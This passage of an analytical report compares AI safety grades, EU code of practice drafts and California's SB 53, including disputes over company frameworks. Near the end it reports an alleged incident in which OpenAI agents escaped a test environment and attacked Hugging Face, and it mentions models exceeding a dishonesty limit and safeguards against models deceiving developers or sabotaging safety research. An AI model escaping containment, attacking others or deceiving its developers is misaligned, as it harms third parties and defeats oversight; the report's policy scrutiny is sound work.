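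These findings support Zhu's line-by-line comparison, in which most changes in the same revisions weakened commitments. But SaferAI's before-and-after comparison lists only changes that reduced a score, so it doesn't show how much either company's total score changed. Anthropic's 34% is SaferAI's grade for version 2.2 of its policy, so it includes credit for the pause commitment that Anthropic later removed.

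### Four editions of the AI Safety Index

The longest-running series of grades comes from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. A panel of six to eight academics and advocates reads a file of evidence on each company and grades the company in six areas, from A+ (4.3 points) to F (0). The overall score is the average of the six area grades.

The Future of Life Institute has published *FLI AI Safety Index 2024*, *AI Safety Index Summer 2025*, *AI Safety Index Winter 2025 Edition* and *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*. At the start of December 2026, it still listed the last of these, from July, as its current edition. The averages and the gap in the bottom rows are calculated from the published scores.

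| Overall grade and score | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C (2.13) | C+ (2.64) | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | D+ (1.32) | C (2.10) | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | D+ (1.55) | C- (1.76) | C (2.08) | C (2.01) |
| Meta | F (0.65) | D (1.06) | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | D (1.11) | F (0.62) | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) |
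| xAI | D- (0.75) | D (1.23) | D (1.17) | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | not graded | F (0.37) | D (1.02) | F (0.47) |
| Alibaba Cloud | not graded | not graded | D- (0.98) | D- (0.87) |
| Mistral | not graded | not graded | not graded | F (0.33) |
| Average, all companies | 1.25 | 1.40 | 1.56 | 1.27 |
| Average, first six companies | 1.25 | 1.57 | 1.74 | 1.63 |
| Gap between the first three and the next three | 0.83 | 1.20 | 1.22 | 1.37 |

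The average score of the six companies the institute has graded every time rose from 1.25 to 1.63. The average for all companies is almost back where it started, but only because the institute added three companies with low scores.

Anthropic's score rose in the first seven months and then stayed flat for a year. OpenAI and Google DeepMind partly closed the gap, while the average for Meta, Z.ai and xAI barely rose, from 0.84 to 0.95. The leader has not fallen and the weaker group has not caught up, so the scores are not bunching as the ceiling hypothesis predicts. The ratchet hypothesis gets little support either, because the leader has stopped improving.

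Among the six companies with a full record, the gap between the top performers and the rest barely changed from July to December 2025. The institute's press release for the December edition, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), nevertheless announced that the top performers were widening the gap. The gap grew in 2026 only because xAI fell. Without xAI, it narrowed slightly, from 1.33 in July 2025 to 1.22 in July 2026.

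The grades for safety frameworks alone rose more steeply:

| Safety framework grade | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | D+ | C | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | D- | C | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | D- | D+ | C+ | C |
| Meta | F | D+ | D+ | C- |
| xAI | F | D+ | D+ | D |
| Z.ai | F | F | D- | D- |
| DeepSeek | not graded | F | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | not graded | not graded | F | D- |
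| Mistral | not graded | not graded | not graded | F |

Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral have no framework. The panel gave Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a little credit for having dedicated safety teams.

### "Moving goalposts"

The Future of Life Institute reported in its two-page summary of the July 2026 edition that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached certain red lines. Reviewers called this "moving goalposts". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presented the finding as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a durable replacement. In the full report, reviewers also criticised rival clauses, which they saw as a weakness in "all the developers".

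The finding about pause pledges is weaker independent evidence than it might seem coming from a panel, because the report attributes the detailed criticism to individual reviewers, who were judging the same documents that Zhu and GovAI analysed. The finding is least convincing for Meta, whose old promise to stop applied only if the company couldn't reduce the danger.

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and panel member for Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026 Edition* (2026), said on the index's web page that companies now plan to release systems even when doing so is demonstrably unsafe. His claim is somewhat stronger than the companies' frameworks support. Meta still requires working safeguards before release, and Anthropic has kept its existing safeguards, although it may now release a model despite a high overall risk.

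Anthropic's framework grade rose from C+ to B- in the same edition. One reviewer wrote that the company's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", but the panel found its framework the most detailed, with clear definitions, risk tiers and outside reviews. The grade combines how thorough a framework is with how firmly it binds the company, so it can rise when a framework becomes more thorough but less binding.

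The same problem affects other companies. OpenAI's grade rose from D- to C after a revision that mostly weakened its existing commitments. Google DeepMind's grade rose from D+ to C+ after version 3.0, although SaferAI marked the company down for that version. It then fell to C after version 3.1, which strengthened more commitments than it weakened. So framework grades don't reliably show whether the written minimum has risen.

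### How far changes in method explain the trend

Much of the improvement between the first two editions probably came from changes in the grading. The institute cut its indicators from 42 to 33 and moved lobbying out of the area that covers openness. In that area, Anthropic rose from D+ to A- and OpenAI from D- to B in seven months, which is faster than companies usually change. The institute also replaced its own indicators for frameworks with SaferAI's. But Meta and xAI published their first frameworks or drafts in those months, so their rise from F to D+ reflects some real improvement.

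Later changes are mostly too small to interpret. OpenAI fell from C+ to C because its score dropped by 0.03, and the July 2026 report lists the new grade as C in its table but C+ in its text. Only four people have served on all four panels. Replacing one of seven reviewers with someone a full letter grade harsher would lower every company's score by about 0.14, which is more than the scores of Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind changed between the last two editions. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't check how much the reviewers disagree.

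Graders may also expect more each year. The institute asks them to use an absolute standard, but in 2026 it gave them a summary of new state laws in California, New York and Illinois to read alongside the EU code. A practice that looked generous in 2024 may now look like bare compliance, so Anthropic could have improved even though its score stayed flat. The two indicators added in 2026, on serious incidents and military use, are less likely to have lowered the average, because they belong to the current harms area, where only Meta's grade fell among the six companies.

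Some points depend on how a company treats the institute. In 2024 the institute lowered a company's openness grade by one step if the company did not answer its survey, and taking part is still one of the indicators. OpenAI declined in 2024 but has since answered, while xAI first failed to answer in 2026. Another indicator is whether a company has endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely. A careful company could reject this political position.

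The institute says it wants to put reputational pressure on companies, and because it favours regulation, it has some reason to present voluntary efforts as failing. However, outside experts do the grading, and the institute publishes the evidence they used. SaferAI's ratings are only partly independent of the institute's, because the institute's July 2025 edition used SaferAI's assessment of frameworks and its July 2026 edition used SaferAI's indicators and evidence. Their rankings still differ. SaferAI puts Meta just ahead of Google DeepMind, while the institute puts Google DeepMind well ahead, partly because it also counts research and testing.

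Stanford University's Foundation Model Transparency Index shows how easily a change of method can produce a trend. It scores developers on how much they disclose about their models, with one point for each of 100 indicators. The average score was 37 in October 2023, 58 in May 2024 and about 40 in December 2025.

For the 2024 edition, the researchers asked developers to submit reports, which revealed new information on about 17 indicators per developer. Most of the 21-point rise therefore came from companies answering a direct request, which suggests outside pressure can increase disclosure. In 2025 the researchers revised the indicators and added companies such as xAI, which scored 14. The fall to 40 may include a real decline in openness, but the averages alone can't show how large it was.

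### Practices that can be followed without grades

The evidence behind the grades is more reliable than the averages, because it includes practices that a company either has or lacks. For example, in July 2025 OpenAI was the only graded company that had published its full whistleblowing policy, and it had done so only after press reports about its restrictive agreements with staff. The institute advised Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI to match it. A year later Anthropic had done so, though California's new law on whistleblowers may have encouraged it. Google DeepMind and Meta had shared some details of their policies, and xAI had published nothing.

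Reviewers, however, found less testing on people over time. In 2024 they praised OpenAI's *uplift studies*, which compare people working with and without a model's help. In July 2025 they credited Anthropic as the only company to have run such a trial for biological risks. In July 2026 they found that no company had run one on the flagship model under review.

Such trials are slow, as Anthropic has pointed out. But two leading companies once ran them, and this demanding practice had not become standard. Neither company had run one on the model that the panel used to grade it in 2026. The panel also found that almost no company had obtained a genuinely independent review of its safety tests, a weakness that reviewers had already criticised in the first edition.

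## How the EU code of practice changed between drafts

The EU's AI Act puts binding duties on companies that offer *general-purpose AI models*, which can do many different kinds of task. The heaviest duties apply to models with *systemic risk*, which by default include any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of these models must test them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act gives little detail on how to do this, so the EU also has a code of practice that companies can sign to help show they comply.

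Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that refuses must show in some other way that it meets its legal duties. According to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an online encyclopedia article, EU regulators will assume that a company following the code meets the matching legal requirements. However, in the final version of the safety chapter of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) wrote that following the code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance.

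### A minimum standard negotiated in public

Thirteen independent experts wrote the code, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, chose them partly because they had no financial interest in the result. About 1,000 participants commented on the drafts, including AI companies, academics, campaign groups and copyright holders. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) also mentions representatives of EU governments. The drafters received 354 written responses to the first draft and 336 to the second, and they met the AI companies in separate workshops.

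*EU AI Act unpacked #26* (2025), by the law firm Freshfields, dates the three drafts to November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and the final text to 10 July 2025. The Act had called for a finished code by 2 May. The final version came about three weeks before the duties it covers took effect.

Outsiders usually see only the final text of a voluntary standard, but the EU code's drafters also published earlier drafts and explained many of the changes, often noting whether companies or other groups had asked for them. These explanations are the drafters' own account and don't identify individual companies, but they show which requirements stayed in despite objections.

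Weakening a draft does not count as erosion in the sense used here, because no company had yet accepted the stronger version. The drafters may also have started with stricter requirements than they expected to keep.

### Five provisions in four versions

| | First draft | Second draft | Third draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risks every signatory must assess | six | five | four | four, plus a search for others across five broad types |
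| Outside evaluation before release | a general commitment | only if the model might add risk or the company lacked expertise | unless the model was safe enough | unless the model resembles a safe one or no evaluator can be found |
| Performance indicators | mostly unwritten | many, some with numerical targets | none | none |
| Publication of frameworks | yes | yes, with redactions | where necessary | a summary, where necessary |
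| Reports of serious incidents | yes, but unclear on near misses | without undue delay, near misses optional | without undue delay | within 2 to 15 days |

The first draft listed six systemic risks: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; automated AI research; manipulation; and large-scale discrimination. *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2024) moved automated research under loss of control, which shortened the list without dropping any risk. The third draft, however, removed discrimination from the compulsory list. Companies had to assess it only if they could reasonably foresee that their model would pose such a systemic risk.

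Critics had already objected to the second draft, which put privacy and some other fundamental rights in a lower tier. They pointed out that the Act's definition of systemic risk includes harm to fundamental rights. But the definition also requires the risk to be specific to the most capable models, and much simpler software can discriminate too.

The final text partly reverses the earlier weakening. The compulsory list still has four risks, but every signatory must also list other possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The signatory must draw on examples that include discrimination and privacy. It then decides which of these risks count as systemic for its model, so it must consider discrimination but may conclude that no further work is necessary.

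The requirement for outside evaluation became stricter after the second draft. Some companies wanted it to be entirely voluntary, warning that there were few qualified evaluators and fearing that it would in effect become a system of official approval. Other participants wanted compulsory testing before release. In the second draft, a company could avoid an outside assessment if it had enough expertise and could show that its model added no risk beyond models already on the EU market.

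*Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2025) reversed the default by requiring a company to get an outside assessment unless it could show that the model was safe enough. The final text keeps this approach but exempts companies that search for a qualified evaluator, for example through a public call lasting 20 working days, and find none. These companies must treat the missing evaluation as an extra source of uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

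One part of the requirement became narrower. The third draft called for outsiders to assess systemic risk, including by testing the model. The final text requires them only to test the model, not to judge whether the company was right to call the remaining risk acceptable.

After release, signatories must also give independent researchers free access to their most capable models, including versions with the fewest safeguards. They can't normally delay publication of the researchers' findings by more than 30 working days. An indicator in the second draft had allowed 60 days' notice.

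The second draft had dozens of performance indicators. For example, 80% of a company's tests for the highest tier of risk should be state of the art, and the company should repeat all the tests relevant to that tier every six months. The drafters dropped every indicator in the third draft and said they had made the reporting duties more precise instead.

This change probably did less harm than it seems. One indicator set a target of two kinds of evidence that did not depend on testing the model, which a company could have met with a market survey and a literature review. The drafters removed it because it was easy to game. Another indicator only required a company's assessments of its own framework to be positive.

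The final text also still includes numerical requirements. For each relevant test, a company must give the AI Office at least five randomly chosen examples of the model's inputs and outputs. A regulator may learn more from these than from a percentage. But the public can't see them, so outsiders can't use them to compare companies as they could have with published percentages.

The clearest decline was in publication requirements. In the second draft, companies had to publish at least their frameworks and their reports on individual models, though they could remove sensitive information. Under one indicator, they had to publish a new version of a framework within 15 working days of sending it to the AI Office. Companies had complained that publishing the model reports was too burdensome and went beyond the Act, and the drafters had already loosened the rules on redaction.

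In the final text, a company publishes a summary of its framework only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk. The AI Office still receives the full document, which may be all a regulator needs. But a race to the top also depends on rivals, customers and recruits knowing what each company has promised.

**Incident reporting.** The second draft required companies to report incidents "without undue delay" and set no fixed deadline. In the final text, the deadline depends on the harm and starts when the company learns that its model was involved:

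- two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights;
- ten days for a death;
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law.

Companies must report an incident even if they have only a reasonable suspicion that the model was involved. They must also keep their records for at least five years, up from one year in the second draft. Incident reporting may have become stricter because it met little resistance. The Act already required it, and participants had mostly welcomed the commitment and asked for more clarity.

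### What companies and campaigners changed

Companies also worried that sending a report on each model to the AI Office would imply that they needed permission to release it. The drafters clarified in the second version that the report was due on the day of release, not before. The final text lets a company deliver the full report up to 15 working days after release if it has sent the AI Office a shorter version and the Office believes the company is acting in good faith. The AI Office may therefore see the test results only after the public has begun using the model.

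Some concessions may have improved the code. The first draft required the report to match the documents a company used for its internal decisions. Companies objected, and the drafters accepted that legal departments might respond by requiring strict approval before staff could study a risk. The drafters asked for the company's reasoning instead.

Another concession made companies harder to compare. The second draft asked them, where possible, to define their levels of risk on a "fixed and comparable scale". The drafters removed this request in the third draft because it conflicted with letting companies define those levels in different ways. Governments had promised at Seoul to develop shared thresholds for severe risks, and the code could have supplied some of them, but it leaves each company to decide how much risk is acceptable.

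The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, said that the safeguards in the third draft had been "considerably diluted" since the first. It objected to the shorter list of risks and weaker protection for whistleblowers, but welcomed the stricter rules on outside assessment. The second draft had a separate commitment on whistleblowing, with detailed indicators, but the final text mentions a policy of not retaliating against whistleblowers only as one example of a healthy attitude to risk. Whistleblowers are also protected by an EU directive, so they lose less in practice than the change in wording suggests.

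Companies were most successful in limiting what they had to publish, while campaigners did better on outside testing. The final text also restored part of the list of risks, which suggests that a minimum standard can rise late in a negotiation when others besides the companies have a say.

### How the code compares with the companies' own frameworks

Much of the code relies on the same if-then commitments as the companies' frameworks. The Ada Lovelace Institute observed that the third draft drew largely on what companies already did and on their earlier voluntary promises.

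The code still goes further than most frameworks of the time. Signatories may develop, release or use a model only if they have judged its systemic risks acceptable, with a margin for error. Only half of the twelve published frameworks set conditions for halting both development and release. The code also requires measurable capability levels, including at least one that the model has not yet reached.

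In several cases the code restored something that a company had recently removed:

- OpenAI had dropped mass manipulation from its framework in April 2025, and three months later the code made harmful manipulation one of the four compulsory risks.
- Anthropic had excluded theft by some employees from its security standard in May, but the code requires protection against insiders.
- Anthropic had also dropped its sixfold safety margin in 2024, and the code requires an "appropriate" margin, though without a number.

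The code may have helped most with governance, where SaferAI found the widest gap between the typical framework and the best existing practices. A larger company can satisfy the code by giving a board committee oversight of systemic risk, putting an executive who does not run research or products in charge of monitoring that risk, and having internal auditors check the work. The Future of Life Institute (2025) compared the code's governance rules with the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and listed no framework for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud.

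The code's requirement to publish safety frameworks is weaker than existing practice. The Seoul signatories had promised to publish their frameworks, while the code requires publication only when necessary. Mistral signed both the Seoul commitments and the code but has never published a framework. If it has a model in the systemic-risk class, the code would allow it to write a framework that only the AI Office sees in full.

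The code also did not stop signatories from loosening their frameworks. Google removed the "2x" from its threshold for AI research two months after the final text called for measurable levels, although it may have a more precise unpublished definition.

Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in 2026. The code's rule against going ahead with unacceptable risk still applies to the company, but Anthropic writes the criteria for acceptable risk, and its policy now makes allowance for the risk that rivals' models already pose. Whether that allowance is compatible with the code depends on whether the AI Office judges the model by the risk it adds or by the total risk.

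### The parts meant to make the standard rise

The code raises the standard mainly through the phrase "state of the art", which it defines as the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond best practice. Best practice means the best methods that the companies generally accept. Companies must test models with methods that are at least state of the art, and their frameworks must meet the same standard.

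Suppose every company tests for biological risk with written questions, and a university then develops a laboratory test that predicts the danger much better. The code's requirement would rise without any change to its text, and a company that kept using only the questions would no longer meet the code, even if all its rivals did the same.

The second draft also had a weaker standard. One of its indicators was whether a framework was as rigorous, broad and deep as those of companies with similar risks. A company could have passed this test by matching its peers, so the test would have become easier if they all did less. The drafters removed it with the other indicators.

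The phrase "state of the art" has drawbacks. Companies first judge for themselves what counts as state of the art, although they must be able to justify their choices to the AI Office. Many duties require only "appropriate" measures, which can include ordinary best practice. A company that invents a better safeguard may also create a new duty for itself. This ratchet effect, described by Weitzman, could encourage companies to keep improvements quiet. The drafters may have reduced the problem by tying the standard to research as a whole, because university researchers and outside evaluators do not have this reason to withhold improvements.

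A signatory must also reassess its framework at least every twelve months, or sooner if it has reason to think the framework is no longer adequate. It must check whether the framework is good enough for the models it expects to have over the next year and whether it has followed its own rules.

The second draft set this interval at six months. In 2026, Microsoft moved its own discussions from every six months to every twelve, and its stated reason for the change would not have applied if the drafters had kept the six-month interval.

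A company must include a changelog with each update to its framework, explaining how and why it changed. It must also give the AI Office the full new version within five working days of approving it. This could discourage the unannounced changes that Zhu found, since the regulator can check the log against the old and new versions. However, the public may get only a summary, whereas outsiders found those changes by comparing complete texts.

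There is no reliable way to raise the code's requirements as a whole. The third draft included recommendations to the AI Office on reviewing the code, and according to its preamble, the office could encourage updates but companies would still have to sign them. The final safety chapter has no review clause, although the Act provides for reviews. Raising the code's requirements would therefore probably take another round of negotiation, and a signatory could refuse the new version. The drafters expected the code to be a temporary measure until formal European standards were ready, and those could be stricter or weaker.

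### Relying on models that already exist

A company can skip some of the code's requirements if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with an existing *safe reference model*. To qualify, the new model must not create a materially different way for harm to happen. It must also score no higher than the reference model on relevant tests, apart from negligible differences, and the company must not know of any other change that would materially increase the risk.

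A model that passes doesn't need outside evaluation for that risk. If it passes for every risk, the company also doesn't need to update its report every six months. For example, if a company released a smaller, cheaper version of its flagship model, repeating every test would be expensive and provide little new information.

The exemption from outside assessment changed in every version from the second onwards. The second draft let companies avoid outside assessment by comparing their model with any systemic-risk model on the EU market, including a rival's. In the third, companies could reuse earlier risk analysis only for models derived directly from a safe one, such as compressed versions of it. The drafters warned that a broad definition of these models could "open a big loop-hole" and asked for criticism. The final text no longer requires the new model to be derived from the reference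 model it is compared with, but the company must know the reference model well, which in practice rules out a rival's closed model.

A reference model must normally have gone through the code's full risk assessment, but a model released before the final text came out can also qualify if there is no good reason to think its risks are unacceptable. A developer can therefore skip outside testing of a new model by using an old one that no outsider tested as the reference. This matters less each year because new flagship models usually score higher than models from 2025.

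On a strict reading, companies can't keep using the exemption for one small improvement after another either. A model assessed under the exemption hasn't had the full assessment, so it should not qualify as the reference for the next model.

The exemption from the security rules may matter more over time. A company doesn't have to follow them for a model that is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. This is sensible because a thief would gain little by stealing a model worse than a free one. But each time a developer openly releases a more capable model, other companies no longer have to protect models below that level. A single developer, even one that never signed the code, can therefore lower this part of the standard for every company that did.

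### Signatories and enforcement

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which covers severe risks, and not the chapters on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign. ALLAI (2025), a Dutch organisation that works on responsible AI, reported that Meta feared the code would hold back innovation in Europe.

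Meta nevertheless moved closer to the code in its 2026 framework, for example by covering loss of control. The Act's binding duties may explain this better than the code does, since they apply to Meta whether or not it signs. California's law had also taken effect by then, so the timing doesn't show which of the three influenced Meta.

The duties began to apply to new models on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. It could start demanding information, examining models and ordering recalls on 2 August 2026 (*Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). Models on the market before the duties began have until 2027 to comply (SCL, *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, 2025).

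On that timetable, enforcement had been possible for only four months by December 2026. Every framework revision that Zhu traced came before enforcement began. Companies made the later ones, including Google's vaguer threshold and Anthropic's removal of its pause commitment, after the code existed but before the AI Office could punish anyone for failing to meet the duties behind it. Those revisions show how companies acted under a code without enforcement, and companies may be more careful about weakening their frameworks now that a regulator can demand an explanation.

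## What happens when law enforces a company's own framework

The EU code specifies what a framework must achieve, while California's Senate Bill 53 lets developers decide most of what their frameworks contain and then requires them to follow what they wrote.

### What the state laws require

The State of California's *California SB 53* (2025) took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that train a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations and, together with their affiliates, have revenue of more than $500 million a year. These companies must write, publish and comply with a framework for catastrophic risks. These are risks that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage, for example through a biological weapon or a model that escapes control.

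The framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment and models used only internally. The law doesn't set thresholds or specify how strong the safeguards must be. Companies must also summarise their risk assessments when they release a model and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or their own compliance, unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it.

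The law penalizes a company for violating its own framework but lets it change the framework without permission or advance notice. A company that makes a "material modification" must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. On a plain reading, a company that can't meet one of its own requirements may rewrite it, release the model and explain the change a few weeks later.

Late amendments weakened the bill in some respects before it passed. They cut the maximum fine from $10 million, added the good-faith exemption and made risk assessments of internal models confidential, according to a California Legislature analysis. Another change strengthened the bill by widening its scope, which an earlier version had limited to disasters with more than 100 deaths, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Georgetown analyst Jessica Ji said in Bloomberg Law's *AI Companies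 Wrestle With Compliance of California Safety Law* (2025) that the companies covered were "basically already doing these things".

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires developers with revenue above $500 million to publish frameworks. It gives them only 72 hours to report a critical incident, and fines reach $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time. It is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

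### A precise promise and a loose one

Laws that enforce a company's own framework make it harder for the company to ignore its promises. They also make breaking any specific promise a possible violation, which gives the company a reason to write vaguer ones.

Suppose a developer releases ten models a year. It can promise to run a particular laboratory test before each release, or promise only "appropriate testing". The specific promise is worth an extra $2 million a year because customers and recruits trust the company more. But the company skips the test twice a year to meet deadlines, and each lapse costs it $0.5 million in bad publicity. Hiring enough testers to run the test every time would cost $1.5 million a year. A new law then adds $1 million to the expected cost of each lapse, through fines, legal fees and more bad publicity.

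The table shows the company's yearly gain compared with making the loose promise. The last column assumes that running every test costs $2.5 million.

| Choice | No law | Law, cheaper testing | Law, expensive testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precise promise, sometimes broken | +$1.0m | −$1.0m | −$1.0m |
| Precise promise, always kept | +$0.5m | +$0.5m | −$0.5m |
| Loose promise | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without the law, the company makes the precise promise and breaks it twice a year. With the law, if testing is cheap enough, it keeps the promise every time, as legislators would hope. If testing is expensive, it switches to the loose promise and may test less often than the eight times a year it managed without the law. The law works best on promises that are cheap to keep, and it discourages expensive ones, such as a pause commitment.

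Both effects may currently be small. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion (Fortune, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, 2026), so the maximum fine equals about eight minutes of revenue. A company would probably worry more about an investigation that exposes internal documents. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* also notes that it is legally unclear what counts as violating a framework.

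The law does little else to constrain a company that chooses a loose promise. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) points out that a developer could identify a substantial catastrophic risk in a model already in use and have no duty under SB 53 to reduce it.

### Early disputes over wording

The first public accusation of violating SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach the High threshold for cybersecurity. The Midas Project said that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework therefore required safeguards against the model deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had not put them in place.

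OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance" (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods. It judged that GPT-5.3-Codex could not, but conceded that it had no definitive test for this ability. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

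OpenAI wrote the disputed passage before SB 53 existed, so the law can't have caused the ambiguity. But the case shows that loose wording helps a company once somebody alleges a violation. The law also had some of its intended effect, because OpenAI had to defend its reading in public, and a knowingly false claim of compliance would itself be a violation.

A second dispute involved Google, which had promised new evaluations whenever an update brought "a material increase in performance". *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, by Brittney Gallagher of the Midas Project, reports that an updated version of Google's Deep Think scored 84.6% that same month on a reasoning test on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. According to Gallagher, Google first said that its evaluations of the older model applied, then that it had run additional ones. SB 53 requires a public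 report when a company substantially modifies a model, but the company sets out in its own framework how it decides what is substantial.

### Separate documents for the law

Anthropic endorsed SB 53. On 19 December 2025, thirteen days before the law took effect, it published a Frontier Compliance Framework separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. Gallagher calls the new document "significantly thinner" and says it defines levels of risk without tying them to binding safeguards. Anthropic also left its pause commitment out of the compliance framework. That commitment was in the Responsible Scaling Policy, and the company removed it two months later.

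A change to the voluntary policy has also changed what the law enforces. Anthropic narrowed the policy's threshold for automated research in July 2026 and revised its compliance framework to match sixteen days later, according to the changelog that Zhu reproduces.

In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it describes as its framework under SB 53, written to meet "baseline legal requirements". It keeps the Preparedness Framework for its own approach, including practices that it says "go beyond current legal requirements" (OpenAI, 2026).

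The new document has three tiers of capability for cyberattacks, for biological and chemical weapons, and for loss of control. OpenAI also firmly promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is above acceptable levels, but it decides what is acceptable and says only that it "may" seek advice from outside experts. The document has no counterpart to the rule at issue in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, which required a particular set of safeguards once a model reached one threshold. If the same dispute arose today, OpenAI could argue that the rule was no longer part of its legal framework.

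Companies have ordinary reasons to keep two documents. California and the EU define risks differently from the companies, and lawyers need a text that covers every legal requirement. Keeping them separate may also protect the more ambitious policy, since a company can publish a detailed goal there without risking a fine each time it falls short. But it also means a company faces less legal risk if it ignores its voluntary policy, though it still faces some because the ban on misleading statements covers anything a developer says about how it manages catastrophic risk.

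Audits will have the same limitation if they check only the legal document. Gallagher expects an auditor would probably find that Anthropic complies with its compliance framework, because the framework is easy to follow. The Illinois audits could therefore confirm that companies keep their promises while giving the public little information about whether those promises are adequate.

Of the changes, xAI's removal of its numerical limit on dishonesty in June 2026 best fits the prediction that promises would become vaguer. According to Gallagher, a week after adopting the limit in August 2025, xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9%, above the permitted 50%, and argued that the limit didn't apply to coding models. Releasing another model above the limit in 2026 could have led to a fine.

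The timing is only suggestive. xAI had also revised its framework on 30 December 2025, two days before SB 53 took effect, and had kept the number. The replacement text uses the EU's term "systemic risk", so xAI may have been thinking more of European rules than Californian ones. Zhu found no published explanation from xAI. California required a justification within 30 days if the replacement was a material modification, but the law doesn't define that term.

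### Revisions before and after January 2026

Zhu grouped the framework revisions by whether the new version came out before or after SB 53 took effect. The first two rows cover only revisions that the company explained in some way, three from before the law took effect and five from after.

| | Before January 2026 | Since January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Material changes that were silent or only partially announced | 60% (92 of 153) | 67% (160 of 239) |
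| Material changes that were silent | 23% | 35% |
| Changes to existing commitments that weakened, removed or relocated them | 78% (113 of 144) | 72% (117 of 162) |

Companies did not become more open about their changes after the law required a justification. Chance could easily produce a gap of seven points among only eight revisions, so the comparison can't show that the law made them less open.

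The two groups also contain different companies. Only Anthropic and Google DeepMind have explained revisions both before and after the date. The share of changes that Anthropic did not announce or only partly announced rose from 56% to 67%, while Google DeepMind's share fell from 75% to 48%.

The cut-off date is another problem because companies knew the law was coming, and any change they made in anticipation counts as "before". Google removed the "2x" from its research threshold a week before the governor signed the bill. The data for Anthropic also cover its voluntary policy rather than its compliance framework, so they can't show whether legal liability made its binding promises vaguer.

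The justification rule was a weak test of whether law can make revisions more open, because a company can satisfy it by explaining in general terms why it changed its framework. Zhu proposes also requiring developers to list each material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment.

### California's case against OpenAI

The most serious enforcement action so far began after agents running on experimental OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. California opened an investigation in August and served a subpoena in late September. In *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), the California Department of Justice said it was also monitoring whether the rest of the industry complied with California law.

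California sued OpenAI in November, and the California Department of Justice's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accused the company of misleading and endangering the public. The department's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of agents took part in an attack lasting about two and a half days, and that OpenAI had missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped the test environment. The state also accuses the company of stonewalling its investigation, according to CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (2026).

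The complaint's heading cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, which are much older than SB 53. The unfair-competition law covers any unlawful business practice, so a breach of SB 53 could still be part of a case under it. By early December, the attorney general had apparently not announced any fine under SB 53.

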